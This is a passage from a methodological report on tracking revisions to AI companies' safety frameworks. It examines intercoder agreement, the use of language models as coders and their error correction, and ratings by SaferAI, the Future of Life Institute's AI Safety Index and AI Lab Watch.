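| Leung and colleagues | Three people coded every item | Not reported with the procedure | Not reported with the procedure |

#### The White House study

Wang and colleagues split the companies' eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two authors scored every company on every indicator, each giving a source and a quotation, and all the authors discussed the disagreements. The two agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, which Wang and colleagues call "substantial agreement".

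That description overstates the agreement. With two possible scores, chance alone produces at least 50% agreement when alpha is calculated from the pooled codes. Alpha would be at most about 0.51, reached if the initial scores split evenly, which is below Krippendorff's 0.667 threshold.

The paper attributes some of the disagreement to ambiguous commitments and to differences in how much detail companies published. The scoring criteria were also refined as disagreements emerged, so 75.6% may understate how well two people would agree using the finished criteria, though confirming this would require a new round of coding.

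#### The study with sixteen coders

Reuel and colleagues had most items scored by one person, with spot checks, and drew random samples for a second, independent score. Alpha was 0.75 for the sample from reports released with new models and 0.83 for the sample from later evaluations. The coders discussed their disagreements, and a lead author then adjudicated them.

These are good results, but people tracking frameworks shouldn't expect to match them. The coders used a four-point scale of detail, from no mention of a test to a full description of its methods. Of their 57 disagreements, 42 were by a single point, which the version of alpha they used penalizes only lightly. "Removed", "weakened" and "relocated" are separate categories rather than points on a scale, so any disagreement between coders would count in full.

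#### Interpreting what a policy permits

Poudyal followed much of the sound procedure but got the weakest agreement. He tested the coding rules on three universities and clarified them before coding the rest with help from an AI system. The second coder worked without AI and could not see the original classifications, reasons or confidence ratings. The two coders agreed on 43 of 75 items, and the 95% interval for kappa was 0.24 to 0.54. Poudyal kept both sets of codes, documented all 32 disagreements and left the original dataset unchanged.

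This study deserves at least as much trust as one that reports no coefficient, since the other study's coders may have disagreed just as often. Poudyal's task was also hard, because coders had to decide whether a policy clearly prohibited some conduct, might prohibit it, or was too unclear to support an answer. By contrast, in *From Vision to Validation* (2025), two researchers sorted passages of national AI strategies into nine themes and reached a kappa above 0.79. People seem to agree more readily on what a passage is about than on what it requires, though these few studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

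Judging whether a developer weakened a commitment is closer to Poudyal's task, so human coders may not agree closely. Zhu has released a package of fifty items that people could code without seeing his answers. This first test would take little effort, but settling the hardest question, whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, would probably require a considerably larger sample. Only 33 of the fifty items involve that choice, and when a language model coded them, the 95% interval for alpha ran from 0.30 to 0.82, which covers everything from poor agreement to reliable coding.

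## Coding with language models

No person has independently coded Zhu's 710 rows, so the only evidence that someone else would reach his results comes from language models. A model also helped with the original coding. Models can apply a long codebook to hundreds of passages and repeat the coding on request. But a model can also misread a clause the same way every time and give a fluent reason for its reading, which makes the mistake hard to notice.

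### A coding run, step by step

Zhu did the first pass with help from a system built on Claude Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's models. The system received both versions of a framework, a list of candidate sentences, the developer's account of the revision, and the codebook. For each commitment, it produced a row with the old and new passages, the codes, a reason, and a confidence grade. For a material change, the row also had to quote the part of the developer's account that mentions it, or record that the account does not mention it.

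In a run like this, the codebook is the prompt, so its gaps matter more than they would for human coders, who learn unwritten conventions in training. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a codebook that sorts statements about European summits by whether the speaker claims credit or shifts blame. Trained coders reached an alpha of 0.78 with it, while independent coders who had only the published text reached about 0.43.

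Models may also follow the everyday meaning of a label instead of its definition. "Removed" is a risky label because it seems to fit any deleted sentence, even when a weaker version of it appears elsewhere. Tai and Li test whether the wording of labels influences a model's answers by replacing the labels with codes such as "L001", keeping the definitions the same, and checking whether the answers change.

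When a model's code differs from the reference code, Tai and Li look for one of four causes: the model misapplied a clear rule, the rule is unclear, the reference code is wrong, or the codebook's concept does not settle the case. They edit the codebook only if the rule is unclear, and then test the edit on texts they did not use to find the problem. The codebook's exemption for illustrations looks like an unclear rule, since it fits DeepMind's deleted "e.g. 2x" benchmark poorly.

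Next, a program searches the stored documents for every passage the model quoted, which catches invented or altered text. Zhu ran 2,130 of these checks, or three per row. The checks cannot show that a genuine passage is the right one, or that no passage exists when the model finds none. For example, the first pass found no counterpart for OpenAI's promise of outside access, so there was no new passage to search for, but all three later runs found a counterpart.

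A model samples its words, and Zhu did not fix the settings that control the sampling, so the model's answers can vary by chance. Repeating the run reveals this variation, but not mistakes the model makes every time. Comparing its answers with a second model's can reveal those mistakes, as long as the second model doesn't make them too.

Human adjudication can catch errors that all the models share, but only if the adjudicator forms an independent view. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports an experiment in which 350 people labeled texts, and some of these people saw a model's suggestions. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster, and people adopted them so often that the distribution of labels changed. Models appeared more accurate when they were graded against those labels. Several of Zhu's adjudication notes begin with "Agree", which suggests that he could see the first-pass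 code when he decided. It would be safer for the adjudicator to code the row before looking at the model's answer.

### How far Zhu's coders agreed

After the first pass, Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually. These were the rows affected by later clarifications to the codebook, the material rows with low confidence, and 50 rows reserved for a second coder. He changed four outcome codes and 56 announcement codes. He accepted the other 466 rows after checking 45 of them and changing one.

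That spot check is weaker evidence than it looks. One error in 45 is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, which would mean more than 50 wrong rows. Zhu also later changed at least three of the rows he had accepted.

Fable 5.1 then coded all 710 rows three more times under the finished codebook, without access to any earlier codes. Zhu's codes differed from those of at least one run on 249 rows, so he reread those rows and revised many of his codes. Fresh instances of the same model re-coded the 249 rows blind. Their codes differed from his revised ones on 92 rows, and he changed his code for 37 of those. Two other Claude models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, coded the fifty reserved rows. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison.

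| Comparison | Rows | Materiality | Outcome | Announcement status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-runs with each other | 710 | 0.92 to 0.94 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Re-runs with the final codes | 710 | 0.94 to 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Blind re-coding with the revised codes | 249 | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Opus 5.5 with the final codes | 50 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Sonnet 5.5 with the final codes | 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
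| Opus 5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 | 50 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

The announcement column covers only rows where the coder had to choose between announced, partially announced and silent. Agreement between re-runs is 0.86 over all 710 rows, but the many rows that required no such choice, such as xAI's, inflate that figure.

The models apply the rules on materiality and outcome very consistently. The 0.43 in the blind re-coding comes from the lopsided case described earlier, in which nearly every row was material. Raw agreement in that re-coding was still 93% on materiality, 83% on outcome and 75% on announcement status.

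Announcement status is coded much less reliably. Opus's and Sonnet's agreement with Zhu falls below Krippendorff's threshold for even tentative conclusions, and both intervals are very wide because there are only 33 rows to compare. The two models agree with each other considerably better than with Zhu. Claude models may share a tendency here, or Zhu may be following a convention that the second coders did not have. Before re-examining the disputed rows, he settled on four additional interpretations of the rules, partly to decide when a vague announcement counts. His description of what the second coders received mentions only the codebook and the accounts, not these interpretations.

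The agreement between the re-runs and the final codes is also somewhat inflated. Over all rows, the runs' agreement with Zhu's announcement codes was 0.69 to 0.71 before he re-examined the disputed rows and 0.84 to 0.85 afterward. He re-examined only the rows where a run disagreed with him and often adopted the run's answer, so the increase isn't independent confirmation.

A different coder would probably change the size of Zhu's results more than their direction. On the fifty reserved rows, the strict silent revision rate is 58% with his codes, 52% with one second coder's and 55% with the other's. The share of weakenings is 85% with his codes and 78% and 77% with theirs.

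### Why the lenient rate fell

At each stage of the coding, Zhu reports a strict rate, which counts partial announcements as silent, and a lenient rate, which does not. The table also gives the p-value from a test of whether the strict rate differs between itemized and narrative accounts.

| Stage | Strict rate | Lenient rate | Itemized against narrative (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first adjudication | 67% | 53% | 0.071 |
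| After the disputed rows were re-examined | 64% | 32% | 0.23 |
| After the blind re-coding was reviewed | 64% | 30% | 0.13 |

From the first stage to the last, silent changes fell from about 200 of 383 material changes to 118 of 392, while partially announced changes rose from about 55 to 134. The strict rate barely moved because the combined total of the two groups only fell from 257 to 252.

A change in the codebook probably explains much of the shift. The version used for the first pass had no code for a partial announcement. Zhu added one the next day, but he applied it much more sparingly in his adjudication than the three re-runs later did. One of the rows that shifted covers the computing-power trigger that Anthropic dropped from version 3.0 of its policy. In its post, Anthropic describes the new schedule of Risk Reports but never says that the old trigger is gone. Someone who read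 only the post would know that the timing of assessments had changed, so "partially announced" is the better code, though it is understandable that the row was first coded as silent.

The strict rate is no more dependable than the other, because it requires separating announced changes from partially announced ones, and almost all of the second coders' remaining disagreements with Zhu are about that distinction. Both second coders agree with him on 94% of rows about whether the account mentions a change at all. On the strict split, one agrees with him on 82% of rows and the other on 79%.

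Readers can recalculate the figures for each stage from Zhu's released coding sheet. To reproduce the sheet, they would have to code everything again, and the result would differ somewhat.

### Coders from one model family

All of Zhu's model coders are Claude models, and the largest part of what they coded is the policy of Anthropic, which makes Claude. That policy's two big revisions account for 165 of the 392 material changes used to calculate the silent revision rate. The models could be biased toward Anthropic, or they could interpret vague passages in its policy more generously because they are more familiar with its vocabulary.

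The final codes show no crude favoritism toward Anthropic, since they record 103 of the 117 changes to its existing commitments as weakenings, but a subtler bias would be harder to detect. When Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, he moved nine changes from "partially announced" to "announced", most of them from Anthropic's version 3.0. One of the nine was the removal of a promise to delete a model's weights in certain security situations. Anthropic wrote in its post that it was restructuring its policy around "more realistic unilateral commitments". Zhu first judged that this phrase referred to the group of promises without mentioning this one, and later that it announced the removal. Both readings are defensible, but a Claude run prompted the second look, and the recoding made Anthropic's account of its changes look more complete.

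An inexpensive way to test for this bias would be to run the same rows through models from OpenAI and Google. If each model codes its own maker's framework more leniently than the others do, their codes for those rows should differ.

Using a different model family would not remove the problem of shared error. Zhu rechecked the rows where at least one model run differed from his code. Any mistake he shared with the models would be among the other 461 rows, where all three runs matched his codes. A tracker should therefore have human coders check a random sample of undisputed rows as well as the disputed ones.

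### Agreement and quality

Recent studies give some reason to trust models with this kind of coding, though none tests exactly this task. Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 models from six developers the same texts and codebooks as three human coders. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the people about as often as the people agreed with one another. The models also disagreed most on the texts that the people disagreed on, which suggests unclear texts or rules cause many of the disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues recommend using disagreement between models to choose passages for human review.

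Their tasks were simpler than tracking commitments because each had a yes-or-no answer about a single text. They also wrote the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, which might have made the codebooks easier for models to follow, but the main findings held in three studies that used the original ones.

In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested whether agreement with people is the right standard for judging models' coding. Three trained coders and five models applied 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The study measured agreement by overlap, which is the number of codes both coders assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. Overlap averaged 0.52 between two people but only 0.30 between a person and a model, so by the usual standard the models did badly. But an education researcher who compared pairs of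 answers without knowing who had produced them preferred the human coding in 51.5% of the decided cases and the model coding in 48.5%, a difference well within chance.

The results varied widely between models. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8's coding to the human coders' in 59% of decided comparisons, but GPT-4o's in only 40%. On some codes, the expert preferred the models' coding even though the human coders had agreed with each other, apparently because the humans had applied the code too narrowly. On others, such as recognizing that a teacher was adapting material to different levels, the expert strongly preferred the human coding.

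The same study shows that agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. When Liu and colleagues ran four of the models twice, each model largely repeated its own coding (kappa of at least 0.87). But even when all five models assigned a code to a message, the human coders had assigned it only 63% of the time. All the models missed about a third of the codes that people assigned.

One expert made all the judgments, so a different expert might have favored the human coders. Two of the seven authors work at the company Colleague AI and the other five at the University of Washington. The study does not name the platform that supplied the messages.

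*Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani, 2026), from the Japan AI Safety Institute, tests a task closer to comparing frameworks. Five models rated how similar pairs of AI safety policy documents were on 15 topics, from 0 to 5, and three human experts rated two of the pairs. The models' scores differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, a large error on this scale. The choice of model also mattered more than the choice of expert.

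Some of that gap comes from the design. The models received only brief descriptions of the scores, with no detailed rubric or examples, and several were fairly small. The experts also sometimes disagreed, giving scores of 0, 2 and 3 on security measures in one pair. They had the summaries and comparisons while scoring, so their scores weren't independent of the automated analysis. Semitsu and colleagues recommend using several models and having people review the output. A codebook as detailed as Zhu's should do better than their prompt, but measuring the improvement requires human codes for comparison.

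### How the choice of model changes conclusions

A model can label most passages correctly and still lead a researcher to the wrong conclusion. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens. It used 13 million labels from 18 models, on 37 tasks from published social science studies, to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than another's. It then checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as human labels.

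The conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with the smallest. Wrong conclusions were most likely when results were near the conventional threshold of statistical significance. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could also try different models and prompts until one gave it. In 94.4% of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%.

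These figures probably overstate the risk with current models. Baumann and colleagues tested models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, which are now far behind the best, and they counted any departure from the human conclusion as an error. Nakamura and colleagues object to treating human labels as the correct answer when people themselves disagree. However, Baumann and colleagues had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so ambiguous cases do not explain most of the errors they counted.

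Zhu's data show how a conclusion can depend on coding decisions. A simple test of whether narrative accounts leave out more than itemized ones gave p = 0.041, which many journals would accept as a finding, but p = 0.10 after he re-examined the disputed rows. Zhu never relied on that test, and he reports that the difference disappeared. His finding that weakenings are silent more often than strengthenings comes from the same kind of test, so it is worth checking with a different model family before anyone relies on it.

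To guard against this, a tracker can choose the model, prompt and codebook before seeing any results, and publish the results of every combination it tries. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes another safeguard, in which researchers commit in advance to running their analysis on the next model to be released, so they cannot tune their prompt to it. Of seven setups that had produced a false result on an existing model, six no longer did so on the next one. Trackers could go further and register their method before a developer next revises its framework, when both the text and the model are still unknown.

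### Correcting a measured share

If people code a random sample of the same rows, a tracker can estimate the model's error rates and correct for them. The correction requires both the model's sensitivity (the share of true weakenings it codes as weakenings) and its specificity (the share of other changes it codes as something else).

Suppose 300 of 1,000 changes are truly weakenings, and the model has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. It finds 270 of the 300 weakenings. It also mislabels 140 of the other 700 changes, so it reports 410 weakenings, or 41% instead of 30%. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for language models, reverses this:

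- Corrected share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
- (0.41 + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.21 ÷ 0.70 = 0.30

With these error rates, the model overstates the share of weakenings when the true share is below two-thirds and understates it when the true share is above that. The 75% that Zhu reports would imply a true share of about 79% at these rates, but nobody knows the real error rates for his data.

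Correcting for a model's coding errors can change an estimate substantially. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, a model classed 23.9% of posts as promotional, and the corrected figure was 15.0%. The corrected figure also depends on whose coding is treated as correct. The share of educational posts fell from 23.3% to 19.5% with the combined human codes as the standard, but it would have been 12.7% with one annotator as the standard and 24.0% with the other.

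The human-coded sample also has to resemble the material it is used to correct. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026) recommends drawing it by the same method as the main sample, because a model may make more errors on some kinds of content than others. Zhu's 249 disputed rows would be a poor choice because they are the hardest to code.

Correcting a model's results with a small human-coded sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the model codes 300 changes and people code a separate random sample of 100 to estimate its error rates. A corrected estimate of 30% would then have a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%. The 100 human codes alone would give about 21% to 39%, so ignoring the model would be more precise in this case. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs, used 250 human-reviewed passages to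 correct the labels on 3,850, and the intervals for the rarer categories were still wide.

Newer methods use the two sets of codes more efficiently. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes two of them, prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning. In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference subtracts the model's average overcount in the human sample from its overall result (in the example, 41% minus 11 points). Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections reduced false positives to the expected level but increased missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using 100 human labels alone often worked best for avoiding false positives.

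### False trends between versions

Error rates that vary between revisions are more dangerous for a tracker because they can create a false trend. For example, a developer might weaken exactly 30% of the commitments it changes in each of two revisions. The first is a light edit, in which the model rarely mistakes another kind of change for a weakening. The second is a complete rewrite, in which the model often misses a commitment's new location and wrongly records a loss.

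| Revision | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edit | 30% | 90% | 95% | 30.5% |
| Complete rewrite | 30% | 90% | 80% | 41% |

The developer appears more likely than before to weaken its promises only because the difficulty of the text has changed. Correcting both figures with the model's average specificity of 87.5% gives shares of 23% and 37%, which widens the false increase from about 10 points to more than 13. Both shares return to 30% only when each revision is corrected with its own specificity.

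*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found this kind of distortion in real data. An automatic scorer judged whether language models had made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. It looked accurate overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. But the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another. Each of these figures came from a small sample. In one comparison, the scorer found a 9.3-point gap between two prompts. When a more careful rater judged the same answers, the gap was 2.3 points, which could have been due to chance.

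That rater was itself a language model, so the study shows that two scorers can disagree unevenly, but not which one was right. Crayton also tried correcting another comparison using error rates estimated separately for each prompt from 48 answers. The interval for the corrected difference ran from about −15 to +20 points, too wide to be useful.

Switching language models can also create false trends. A tracker may replace last year's model because it is no longer available or worth using. If one model codes the 2025 revisions and another codes the 2026 ones, a change in the results may come from the switch, so the new model should also re-code the old revisions.

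The most reliable remedy is for a person to code every row, which takes less work here than in most fields that use these corrections. At five minutes a row, one person could code all 710 of Zhu's rows in about 60 hours, and checking a new revision would take only a fraction of that. The models could then serve as second coders and flag rows to recheck, and no one would need to estimate their error rates.

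## Rating each version against a fixed checklist

A tracker can score each version of a developer's commitments against the same criteria and compare the scores. This doesn't require matching passages between versions, so it works even when a developer has rewritten the whole document, and readers can also compare scores across companies. However, a score combines many commitments, so someone who sees only the total can't tell which of them changed.

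### SaferAI's criteria

The most detailed ratings of frameworks come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Stelling and colleagues, who carried out its study, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. They derived the criteria from a model of risk management that Campos and colleagues had adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria belong to four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score:

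- Risk identification: how the developer finds and describes risks, including kinds that nobody has listed yet
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk the developer will accept, and which measurable thresholds put that limit into practice
- Risk treatment: which safeguards the developer uses, and how it checks that they work
- Risk governance: who makes decisions, who audits them, and what the developer tells the public

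Within each dimension, the researchers gave more weight to the criteria they considered more important. A criterion scores 0% if the framework never mentions it, 10% if the framework barely acknowledges it, and 25% if the framework partially covers it. The higher scores are 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. A commitment worded with "may" scores lower than one worded with "will", though the scale doesn't specify how much lower.

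One criterion is whether the developer has described, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. xAI scored 50% on it. Its framework focuses on misuse that could cause more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and the researchers accepted that as an implied limit. But xAI set no limit for losing control of a model, the other risk its framework covers.

Twelve companies and 65 criteria make 780 scores, each published with its reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

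| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
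| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a demanding standard, which they call aspirational. They point out that other industries took decades to develop such practices. A median of 18% therefore doesn't mean that the typical framework meets 18% of what safety requires.

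The study also calculates a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that matched the best framework on every criterion. That company would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. The ceiling is a good answer to the objection that the standard is out of reach, since each practice it counts is already written down by at least one company. It is weaker evidence that one company could carry out all of them together.

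### How a revision changes the score

A revision lowers a score when the new text meets a criterion less fully than the old. The researchers gave OpenAI 10% for risk culture, for example, partly because its 2025 changelog lowered the priority of safety drills.

That loss hardly affects OpenAI's total. Risk culture makes up a third of the culture score, which makes up a tenth of governance, which makes up a quarter of the total. The criterion therefore carries about 0.8% of the overall weight (1/3 × 1/10 × 1/4). Even a fall from 100% to 10% on it would have lowered the total by less than one point.

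External auditing carries more weight, at 2.5% of the total. OpenAI scored 50% because it promises outside testing of its safeguards only under certain conditions and does not commit to an outside audit of whether it follows the framework. The 2023 beta promised independent audits of OpenAI's evaluations. If the beta would have scored 75%, which is only a guess, the weaker promise lowered OpenAI's total by about 0.6 points.

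A gain elsewhere can hide a loss completely. SaferAI's audit score is the average of two equally weighted criteria, on which OpenAI scored 0% and 50%. Suppose OpenAI now set up an internal audit function and dropped its promises of outside checks:

| Criterion | Weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit function | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| External auditors | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Audit score | | 25% | 25% |

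The audit score is (0.5 × 0) + (0.5 × 50) = 25% before the revision and (0.5 × 50) + (0.5 × 0) = 25% after it. The governance score and the total also stay the same, although nobody outside the company would check its work anymore. A coder tracing commitments would have recorded a removal and an addition.

A tracker that uses ratings should therefore publish the change on every criterion and count the falls and rises separately. SaferAI's published scores are detailed enough for this, as long as someone scores both versions.

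### Strengths and limits

Ratings are better than tracing at finding promises that a developer never made. Stelling and colleagues found no company that commits to a process for discovering new kinds of risk, and all twelve scored 10% or less on that criterion. Seven scored zero for internal audit. A coder who starts from the commitments in an old version would record neither gap, because the old version had no such commitment to trace.

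Ratings also show how strong a company's commitments were before it changed them. Cohere has the lowest score, but it doesn't appear in Zhu's counts of weakened commitments because it has only one labeled version of its framework. Anthropic weakened the most commitments in those counts, but it had also written one of the most demanding frameworks. A tracker that published only the number of weakened commitments would make Cohere look the most reliable, even though it promised the least.

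The main weakness for tracking is that SaferAI scores whether a commitment is present and how fully the framework describes it, but not whether it is adequate. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company could score well for having thresholds while setting them too high to catch a dangerous model. Similarly, if xAI had loosened its August 2025 limit on answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions from one in 20 to one in five, its score might not have changed, because the threshold would still have been clear and measurable.

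Changes outside the checklist can also go unnoticed. When Meta deleted "match or", it narrowed its framework's scope but left the safeguards unchanged, so a rater who scored those safeguards could easily have given both versions the same marks. Companies that know the criteria can also write their commitments to satisfy them. Stelling and colleagues warn that public ratings may encourage strong commitments made mainly for reputation.

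Scores from different rounds are hard to compare if the checklist or the evidence changes. In 2024, SaferAI scored everything a company had published, including system cards and research papers. It now scores only frameworks, because companies differ greatly in how much they publish and a research paper may describe something the company did only once. The change is sensible, but it could account for some of the drop in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's scores since 2024. A tracker that changes its checklist should also rescore the old versions of the frameworks with it, to separate the effect of the new checklist from changes in the frameworks themselves.

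Each score also has to refer to a single version. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of the RSP, because version 3.0 came out after scoring ended. The published reasoning for xAI's score includes passages from the finished version alongside a sentence that begins "Under this draft risk management framework", which appears to come from the February draft. Mixing versions probably made little difference to xAI's score, but it could let a company keep earning points for a promise it has dropped.

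### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The July 2026 edition, the fourth since November 2024, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, watermarks, user privacy, whistleblower protection and military use. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

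Seven experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, then graded the companies. They gave letter grades based on absolute standards, but each could decide how to weight the indicators. Not every expert graded every domain. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the six domain scores, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). It keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the experts agreed.

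| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

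These grades track changes in published commitments only coarsely. The frameworks domain is only a sixth of the overall score, so a company whose framework fell from a B- to a C- would lose about 0.17 points overall, roughly half the distance between neighboring grades. Small differences can also change the letter grade. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 needed for a C+, though one passage in the institute's report gives it a C+.

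Even the frameworks grade depends on more than the text of a company's framework. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, but both received a D-, partly because they have signed safety commitments and have dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework and revised it repeatedly, received a D.

The indicators have changed too. The July edition keeps 35 from the previous edition and adds two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in the domain on current harms, where xAI got an F. xAI also didn't answer the survey, though it had for the previous edition. Its fall from a D to an F isn't evidence that it weakened its framework, though it may well reflect worse conduct.

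Some indicators reflect the institute's own priorities. Two of the ten indicators on information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Readers who reject that call may still want to know whether companies keep their safety commitments in place.

#### The finding on pauses

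The Index's most relevant result for tracking is in its written findings. According to these, four companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI) had promised to pause on their own if a model came close to certain red lines, and all four have since "weakened or voided" those promises. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel is concerned that all the companies could end up with lower standards if each may relax its own when a competitor does.

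The finding groups together quite different changes. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause with a conditional promise to consider pausing. For OpenAI, a reviewer cited the clause on competitors, which is more about adjusting safeguards than pausing. The same version of OpenAI's framework still required halting development of models with "Critical" cyber capabilities. Meta's change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models fits the description if withholding a release counts as a pause.

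The Index says Google DeepMind effectively voided pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework. The findings don't show the old and new wording side by side for any of the four companies, so readers have to go back to the frameworks to check them.

The Future of Life Institute also notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have publicly supported the option of a pause. Their support depends on well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone can verify. A company can support such a joint pause and still have dropped a promise to stop alone. The institute objects that these proposals do not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

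Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded more broadly that the voluntary system "has begun eroding" before governments have a durable replacement. The loss of pause commitments supports this, since they were among the strongest promises in the frameworks. But the Index also found that five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks, and it did not count how many commitments became stronger or weaker.

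An overall grade can stay the same even when a developer drops a major commitment. In February 2026, between two editions of the Index, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, yet it received a C+ in both. It also received the highest grade for its framework in the July edition, where reviewers judged the framework the most detailed. The institute urges Anthropic in its recommendations to reverse the change, but someone comparing only the overall grades would not know about it.

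### AI Lab Watch and the differences in ranking

AI Lab Watch is Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard rating AI companies on safety. He rebuilt it in May 2025 so that readers could click on any score to see the information behind it. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) wrote, "I don't feel great about the numbers", and said he saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

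Readers asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers, and what a score of 50% or 37% meant. Stein-Perlman replied that the numbers contained a lot of real information and were much better than any existing substitute. A designer of the site added that they help readers find the parts worth reading, such as categories in which companies' scores differ widely. That is a reasonable use for any of these ratings. SaferAI defines each step of its scale in words, which partly answers the question of what a score means, but a weighted total of 65 such steps has no equally plain definition.

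AI Lab Watch no longer appears to be maintained. As of July 2026, its last update was on September 15, 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. That was before Anthropic's version 3.0 and Meta's version 2, but it is still useful as a record of how things stood then. The institute also used AI Lab Watch's list of safety research for the Index, after adding newer work. SaferAI, by contrast, had updated its ratings by July 2026.

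The three projects disagree most visibly about Google DeepMind and Meta. SaferAI's study puts Meta slightly ahead, at 21% to 20%. AI Lab Watch gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, and the Index gives DeepMind a C and Meta a D+. SaferAI and the Index also both cover Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and their rankings differ only in the order of DeepMind and Meta.

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to what each project measures. They score only the text of the frameworks, and Meta's describes threat scenarios in more detail than DeepMind's, which relies more on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". The other two projects also count things like published safety research, and Meta's framework can't make up for its shortfall there.

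That explanation is probably right about the overall scores, but the Index also puts DeepMind ahead in its frameworks domain, which uses SaferAI's four dimensions and draws on its evidence. Both companies had issued new versions by the time the panel graded them. The panel's experts could also choose their own weights, which can change the order when two companies are this close. In SaferAI's study, Meta leads in three dimensions and DeepMind leads in risk treatment, by 27% to 20%. If risk treatment counted twice as much as each of the others, DeepMind would lead overall, by 21.8% to 21.0%.

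## Model cards and policy statements without version numbers

To trace commitments or rate frameworks, researchers need to know which text replaced which. A developer writes a new model card for each model and usually leaves the old one online, so the new card doesn't replace the old one. When a developer changes a policy statement on a web page, it usually overwrites the old text, so the page no longer shows what was replaced.

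### Comparing one model's card with the next

Most sentences in a model card describe tests the developer has already run, and Zhu's codebook excludes such sentences. Comparing cards therefore mainly shows changes in what a developer does and discloses, and only occasionally changes in what it promises. The comparison is still useful because a developer may promise in its framework to publish certain results, and readers would look for them in the card.

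Suppose one card reports a test of whether the model helps novices make biological weapons, and the card for the next model doesn't. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The developer stopped running the test, or still runs it but no longer publishes the result.
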